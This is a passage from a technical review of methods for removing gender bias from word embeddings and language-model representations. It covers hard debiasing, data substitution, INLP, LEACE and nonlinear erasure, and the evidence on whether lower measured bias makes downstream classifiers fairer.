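They then ran the program on Bolukbasi and colleagues' debiased vectors. The names still fell into groups whose shares of women ranged from 99 per cent to 5 per cent, but the groups at the extremes had far fewer associations than before. The two groups with the smallest shares of women had none, and the one with the largest share had only two in the twelve strongest categories, one of which included *registered nurse*. These results are more favourable to hard debiasing than Gonen and Goldberg's, but the two are compatible. A search through thousands of words needs a stricter threshold than a test of one suspected stereotype, so it misses weaker associations.

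Racial associations remained, as one would expect after removing only gender. One group of names, about half of them typical of Black Americans, was still linked to *rapper*, *basketball* and *aggravated robbery*.

Swinger and colleagues also looked for indirect bias, but in the original vectors. *Hostess* is closer to *volleyball* than to *cornerback*, a position in American football, while *cab driver* is closer to *cornerback*. A job applicant's college sport could therefore stand in for gender or race even with the name removed. They checked 2,713 such combinations in the Google News vectors, and 99 per cent showed the same pattern. That figure overstates the problem, because the program had picked all these words for their association with particular groups of names, which already made the pattern likely. It still supports their conclusion that removing names will probably not be enough.

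### When debiasing made a classifier worse

Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, tested hard debiasing on the occupation task from *Bias in Bios*. One of them, Tolga Bolukbasi, had helped to invent the method. They used a recurrent neural network with GloVe vectors that stayed fixed during training. They measured the gap between men and women as De-Arteaga and colleagues had, but averaged its size over all occupations. They also trained a second classifier to guess a person's gender from the network's internal summary of the biography:

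| Input | Accuracy on occupations (%) | Average gap between men and women (points) | Accuracy on gender (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GloVe | 81.8 | 9.1 | 86 |
| Scrubbed text | 80.4 | 7.0 | 68 |
| Hard debiasing | 80.7 | 11.9 | 88 |
| Hard debiasing with no exempted words | 81.7 | 6.9 | 66 |

Hard debiasing widened the gap by almost a third. Prost and colleagues explain this with the average gender component of the words in each biography. About 95 per cent of the words are neutral, but their small gender components add up to a lot of noise. With ordinary GloVe, this noise partly hides the signal from words such as *she* and *his*, so the averages for men's and women's biographies overlap heavily. Hard debiasing sets the gender component of neutral words to zero and leaves gendered words unchanged, which makes the person's gender much easier for the network to detect.

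Neutralising every word, including *he* and *she*, solved that problem. After equalising, the words in each pair have the same vector, so the network cannot distinguish them. Most of the benefit came from merging the pairs, which by itself cut the gap to 8.0 points, while projection alone raised it to 10.3. But such vectors are useless for any task that depends on the difference between *he* and *she*.

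Hard debiasing has also had disappointing results in other tests in working systems. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a study by Sahlgren and Olsson in which debiasing Swedish vectors did not have the desired effect on the tasks they chose.

Hard debiasing made the pronoun program that Zhao and colleagues tested fairer, probably because the program's bias had a different source. That program has to use the pronoun, and it makes errors when the job title leans towards one gender. Hard debiasing removes that lean. The occupation classifier does not need the pronoun but learns to use it anyway, and hard debiasing leaves *she* as informative as before.

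## Later debiasing methods and how they were tested

Hard debiasing removes one direction from trained vectors, which leaves *nurse* and *receptionist* as close together as before. Later researchers tried to remove more of the bias. Some rewrote the training text so that gender associations would not form, and others trained classifiers to predict gender from the vectors and removed whatever information the classifiers used. These methods usually do better on tests of the vectors, but there is much weaker evidence that they make systems built on those vectors fairer.

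### Swapping genders in the training text

In 2018 Kaiji Lu and colleagues proposed counterfactual data augmentation. A program copies the corpus and swaps the words of 124 gendered pairs in the copy, so that "the woman cleaned the kitchen" becomes "the man cleaned the kitchen". It then trains the vectors on both the original and the copy. A refined version of the method doesn't swap pronouns that refer to a named person, because otherwise the copy would refer to Queen Elizabeth as "he".

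Hall Maudslay and colleagues pointed out that this exception can make bias worse. If a sentence calls Tom a successful executive and refers to him as *he*, it appears unchanged in both copies, which strengthens the link between *he* and *executive*. Their alternative, counterfactual data substitution, swaps the gendered words in each document with a probability of one half, without duplicating any text.

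It also swaps first names, using pairs drawn from the 2,500 most frequent names of each gender in American Social Security records. The names in each pair are about equally common and equally specific to one gender. If the program swapped *John* with *Taylor*, a name that men and women share, many sentences about men would still be about men. If it swapped *James* with the rare name *Sybil*, *Sybil* would appear mostly in sentences written about men and become a new marker of masculinity.

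They trained word2vec on news text and on Wikipedia and repeated the clustering test. They scored it with the V-measure, which is 1 if the clusters match the words' original gender lean perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated to it. Substitution with names lowered the score from about 1 to 0.42 for news and 0.61 for Wikipedia. Adding the same names to hard debiasing lowered it by only 11 per cent for news and 1 per cent for Wikipedia, so the longer word list does not explain the improvement.

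Yet a classifier could still recover the original lean for 88.9 per cent of words in the Wikipedia vectors. The two methods' ranking also reversed on the association test for men's names and careers. In the news vectors, substitution reduced the effect size from 1.74 to 1.45, while hard debiasing and names reduced it to 0.59.

Substitution kept the gender information that people want. On 506 family analogies, such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece", it made slightly fewer errors than ordinary news vectors, which had an error rate of 9.3 per cent. The best version of hard debiasing had an error rate of 27.1 per cent. The main drawbacks of substitution are that it requires retraining the vectors and that many words have no counterpart to swap with. *Breastfeed* has none, and swapping *manager* with *manageress* treats *manager* as a man's title.

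### Removing a second direction

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Double-Hard Debias*, suspected that word frequency distorts the gender direction. To test this, they added extra copies of sentences containing *boy* to a corpus and retrained GloVe. The length of the vector from *boy* to *girl* changed by 5.8 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent for the vector from *man* to *woman*.

Their method therefore removes another direction before the gender direction. To choose it, a program removes each of the main directions of variation in turn, applies hard debiasing and runs the clustering test. It then picks the direction whose removal gives the lowest score.

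With GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia, the clusters matched the words' original gender lean for 100 per cent of words before debiasing, 62.1 per cent after hard debiasing and 55.5 per cent after double-hard debiasing. The last figure makes the method look better than it is, because the program chose the direction to remove using this same score on strongly gendered words. Nor is the figure evidence that the direction is closely related to word frequency. The figure for hard debiasing is far below the 92.5 per cent that Gonen and Goldberg found with other vectors, so the result depends heavily on the embedding and on details of the procedure.

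The evidence from an application is better. On the pronoun task that Zhao and colleagues used, the gap in favour of stereotyped sentences was 29.0 points with ordinary GloVe, 19.7 with hard debiasing and 7.7 with double-hard debiasing. Accuracy on ordinary text hardly changed. But hard debiasing with no exempted words reduced the gap to 10.4 points, so much of the gain may not require the second direction.

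Sugino and Itoh (2025), in *Visualization for interactively adjusting the de-bias effect of word embedding*, subtract only a fraction of a word's gender component and let the user set that fraction for each category of words. They found that in Japanese word vectors, full debiasing changed how a program categorised words much more in some categories than in others.

### Letting a classifier find the directions

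Bolukbasi and colleagues estimated the gender direction from ten pairs of words that they had thought of. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, let a classifier find it. A linear classifier gives each vector x a score

w · x + b

and predicts one gender if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The vector w is the direction the classifier relies on, and the program removes it:

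x′ = x − (x · w) w / |w|²

Now w · x′ is 0 for every word, so this classifier gives every word the same score. Another classifier might still predict gender using a different direction. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) therefore trains a second classifier on the new vectors, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear classifier predicts gender better than guessing.

Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on GloVe vectors, using 7,500 words that leaned male, 7,500 that leaned female and 7,500 neutral ones. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-leaning from female-leaning words fell from 100 to 49.3 per cent. The first ten rounds lowered it to 54.4 per cent, while removing the offsets of the ten hand-picked pairs lowered it only to 80.7 per cent. Gender is evidently spread over many directions that people would not think to list.

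The clusters disappeared almost completely, and three association tests with first names were no longer significant. But a small neural network still recovered the words' gender lean with 85.0 per cent accuracy. The correlation between a profession's original lean and that of its neighbours fell only from 0.85 to 0.73.

An outside test suggests that most of INLP's rounds are unnecessary. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) removed a single direction, the difference between the average male-leaning vector and the average female-leaning one. This protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the neighbours of random words less. INLP did better on the association tests, but most of its effects appeared after linear classifiers had stopped working, so the researchers doubt that the extra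 rounds remove subtler forms of bias.

### What "no linear classifier" means

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why one direction can be enough. Let X be a vector and Z the gender attached to it. No linear classifier can predict Z from X better than by ignoring X if and only if the two groups have the same average vector:

E[X | Z = female] = E[X | Z = male]

The proof in one direction is short. The average score of the female group is w · E[X | Z = female] + b. If the two groups have the same average vector, the male group has the same average score for any w. The usual losses that classifiers minimise are convex, so replacing a group's scores with their average never increases the loss. The classifier could therefore give every word the same score and do at least as well.

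Equal averages leave a great deal of room for other differences. In this invented example, the first two words lean female and the last two lean male:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ × x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| receptionist | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| engineer | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| pilot | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Both groups have the average (0, 0), so training a linear classifier on these words leads to w = 0. Yet the product of the two numbers identifies the group every time, and a small neural network can learn to compute it. (A line drawn by hand could still put three of the four words on the correct side. The theorem covers classifiers trained with a convex loss, not every possible line.)

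LEACE equalises the averages while changing the vectors as little as possible. For two groups, let δ be the difference between their averages, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the entries of the vectors vary together. Then

LEACE(x) = x − δ × [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)] / [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ]

Haghighatkhah and colleagues tested a single projection that, like LEACE, moves each vector along δ. LEACE uses Σ to set how far each vector moves, which minimizes the average squared change.

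### Gender among the nurses

Both INLP and LEACE went through the occupation task from *Bias in Bios*. Here the gap between men and women is a root mean square over the 28 occupations:

| Method and vectors | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Gap before (points) | Gap after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, fastText | 78.1 | 73.0 | 18.4 | 8.9 |
| INLP, BERT | 80.9 | 75.2 | 18.4 | 9.5 |
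| LEACE, BERT | 79.3 | 77.3 | 19.8 | 8.4 |
| LEACE, BERT, classifier fitted again | 79.3 | 78.1 | 19.8 | 15.8 |

The last row shows what happened when Belrose and colleagues refitted the occupation classifier on the erased vectors. It became slightly more accurate, but about two thirds of the improvement in fairness disappeared. Although no linear classifier could tell men from women across all the biographies, the refitted occupation classifier still used some difference between them.

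A proof by He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, offers a likely explanation. Suppose that 80 per cent of the women in a dataset are nurses and 20 per cent are surgeons, and that the men are the reverse. Let a linear score average n for nurses and s for surgeons, with no difference between men and women in the same job. The averages are then

women: 0.8n + 0.2s

men: 0.2n + 0.8s

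and they differ by 0.6(n − s). Erasing gender from the whole dataset requires this difference to be zero, so n must equal s and the score can no longer tell nurses from surgeons. If the score is to remain useful, men and women within at least one of the jobs must have different averages, and a classifier can read gender there.

He and colleagues tested this on images of faces and chest X-rays, not text. In all four face models, the attribute that LEACE had erased could still be read among images with the same task label. Their version of LEACE equalises the averages within each label, and on the X-rays it recovered most of the accuracy lost with ordinary LEACE.

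Ravfogel and colleagues had anticipated the problem, and for the biographies they trained each gender classifier on one occupation at a time. This makes erasure much more demanding, and they removed up to 300 directions from the BERT vectors, which helps explain the larger loss of accuracy. They also showed that INLP lowers accuracy more when the task and the attribute are correlated. In a sentiment task on tweets, accuracy fell from 76 to 75 per cent when the happy tweets came equally from Black and white writers, but from 84 to 67 per cent when 80 per cent of the happy tweets came from Black writers.

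### Erasure that resists neural networks

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that nobody can protect vectors against every nonlinear classifier without damaging them, unless they know in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, gender could be encoded in the vectors like an encrypted message. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, also call the problem largely open.

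*Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces INLP's linear classifiers with neural networks and moves each vector to the boundary where the network's output favors neither gender. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys's recruitment study uses adversarial training instead, but Ravfogel and colleagues cite evidence that a new classifier of the same design as the adversary can often recover the attribute.

Another group of methods maps the vectors into a space with many more dimensions, where curved patterns become straight, and erases gender linearly there. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, explain that this stops only classifiers that are linear in the new space. Their method trains a network to produce new vectors that minimise

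dependence on gender − dependence on occupation

They measure dependence with a statistic called HSIC. With suitable settings, it is zero only if two variables are completely independent, so it detects patterns like the product in the example above. Erasing gender conflicts with preserving accuracy, so they erase it in small steps and record how much accuracy is lost at each step. Their method kept more accuracy than the competing methods at every level of erasure, and it lost less with vectors from more capable language models.

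Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses a vector into a code and the other rebuilds the vector from it. They give the second network the person's gender separately, so the code does not need to contain it. Training minimises

error in rebuilding the vector + λ × dependence between the code and gender

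If the rebuilding is perfect and the code is independent of gender, the code keeps everything except gender. On BERT vectors of biographies, this method preserved more occupational information than that of Akbari and colleagues at the same level of erasure, and it did not use occupation labels.

The guarantee assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of gender, which is false for occupations. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is idealised, and small departures from it did little harm in a simulation. Training may also fall short of the perfect case, so anyone using the method still has to test the result with the strongest classifiers available.

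### Training BERT on swapped sentences

Contextual models have no fixed table of word vectors to correct, so Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025) trained the models further in *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*. They collected news sentences that contained an occupation and a gendered word, added a copy of each with the gender swapped, and continued BERT's usual training on the combined set, which had about 6,500 sentences for each kind of gendered word.

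To measure bias, they hid the gendered word in 51 sentence patterns such as "[blank] dreams of being a good engineer". For each of 60 occupations, they averaged the base-2 logarithm of P(he) / P(she) over the patterns. The score is the average size of these 60 numbers, ignoring their signs:

| Hidden words | BERT-base before | BERT-base after | BERT-large before | BERT-large after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
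| he, she | 1.27 | 0.08 | 1.98 | 0.15 |
| his, her | 2.51 | 0.36 | 2.55 | 0.47 |
| men's, women's names | 1.37 | 0.44 | 1.82 | 0.11 |

A score of 1.27 means one pronoun is typically 2.4 times as likely as the other, and 0.08 means they are almost equally likely. The reduction is large, but every training sentence contained one of the 60 occupations in the test, and Hossain and colleagues trained a separate version of the model for each row of the table. The result may not extend to other jobs or other signs of gender.

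In another test, the debiased models classified film reviews with almost the same accuracy as before. This result shows that the models remained useful, but not that a program built on them would treat men and women more equally.

### When the vectors change and the system does not

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested the assumption that reducing bias in word vectors also reduces it in systems that use them. They trained hundreds of models on word2vec and fastText vectors, some to work out whom a pronoun refers to and others to detect hate speech. They tested both tasks in English, and hate speech detection in Spanish as well.

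For each model, they compared the WEAT score of the vectors with differences in the program's precision and recall between groups. To get a wide range of scores, they made some vectors less biased and others more biased. One technique removed sentences that fitted stereotypes or went against them, up to 5 per cent of the training text. The other moved finished vectors closer together or further apart. They avoided hard debiasing because it leaves a word's neighbours in place.

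No correlation held across tasks, languages and embeddings. The clearest was a moderate positive correlation for pronouns with word2vec, where WEAT and the application test both use common career words. It disappeared with fastText. For recall in English hate speech, the correlation was positive when the researchers had edited the vectors and negative when they had edited the text. In Spanish, gender bias showed no positive correlation in any condition, and the correlation for precision was negative with fastText. A negative correlation means that measured bias in the program tended to rise as the WEAT score fell.

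Before any debiasing, the English program also had different precision gaps depending on the embedding. With fastText, it was 10 points more precise on hate speech against men than on hate speech against women, while with word2vec it was 4 points less precise. Because these gaps are in opposite directions, a change to the vectors that narrows one could widen the other.

The same mismatch appears in Wang and colleagues' results, although their paper does not discuss it. Hard and double-hard debiasing had almost the same effect size for the association of men's names with careers (1.55 and 1.53) but very different pronoun gaps (19.7 and 7.7 points). Gender-neutral GloVe raised the association of men with mathematics from 0.55 to 1.21 but cut the pronoun gap from 29.0 to 12.0 points.

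Debiasing word vectors can also make outcomes less equal. In Prost and colleagues' occupation classifier, hard debiasing widened the gap between men and women.

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' analysis with WEAT lists taken from the application tests. The correlation became moderate to high for pronouns, but there was still little or none for hate speech. Even with a WEAT score of zero, the pronoun program's accuracy differed by about 10 points between sentences that fitted stereotypes and those that did not, so the program still needs to be tested directly when the WEAT score is good.

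Results for language models also depend on the test material. Earlier work had found a strong correlation between gender information in a model's vectors and bias in its output, measuring both on the same dataset. When Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, measured the vectors on a different dataset from the output, one measure explained only 2.5 per cent of the variation in the other. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) similarly concludes that a model's associations are not a reliable guide to its decisions. Bai and colleagues' results for GPT-4 suggest that associations do predict decisions, though both measures came from one prompt.

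Changing a system's training data may reduce bias more dependably than changing its vectors. Hossain and colleagues describe a 2019 study of ELMo in which adding gender-swapped text to the training data of a pronoun-resolution program reduced its bias, while neutralising the vectors worked mainly in simple cases.

The main methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it removes | What a program can still recover | Evidence from applications |
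|---|---|---|---|
| Data substitution with names | Unequal contexts of paired words and names in the training text | Original lean of 88.9% of strongly gendered words (Wikipedia) | Film-review accuracy roughly unchanged; no test of bias |
| Double-hard debiasing | The gender direction and one other | Association of men's names with careers (1.53) | Pronoun gap down from 29.0 to 7.7 points |
| INLP | Every direction that successive linear classifiers find | Gender lean, by a neural network (85.0%) | Occupation gap roughly halved; accuracy down 5 to 6 points with fastText and BERT |
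| LEACE | The difference between group averages | Nonlinear patterns, and gender within a single occupation | Gap down from 19.8 to 8.4 points, but 15.8 after fitting the classifier again |
| Nonlinear erasure (Akbari; Simai and their colleagues) | Statistical dependence on gender, curved patterns included | Nothing in the ideal case; unknown for untested classifiers | Better trade-off between erasure and occupation accuracy than earlier methods |
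| Further training on swapped sentences | BERT's preference for one pronoun or set of names beside 60 occupations | Not tested beyond those occupations | Film-review accuracy roughly unchanged; no test of bias |
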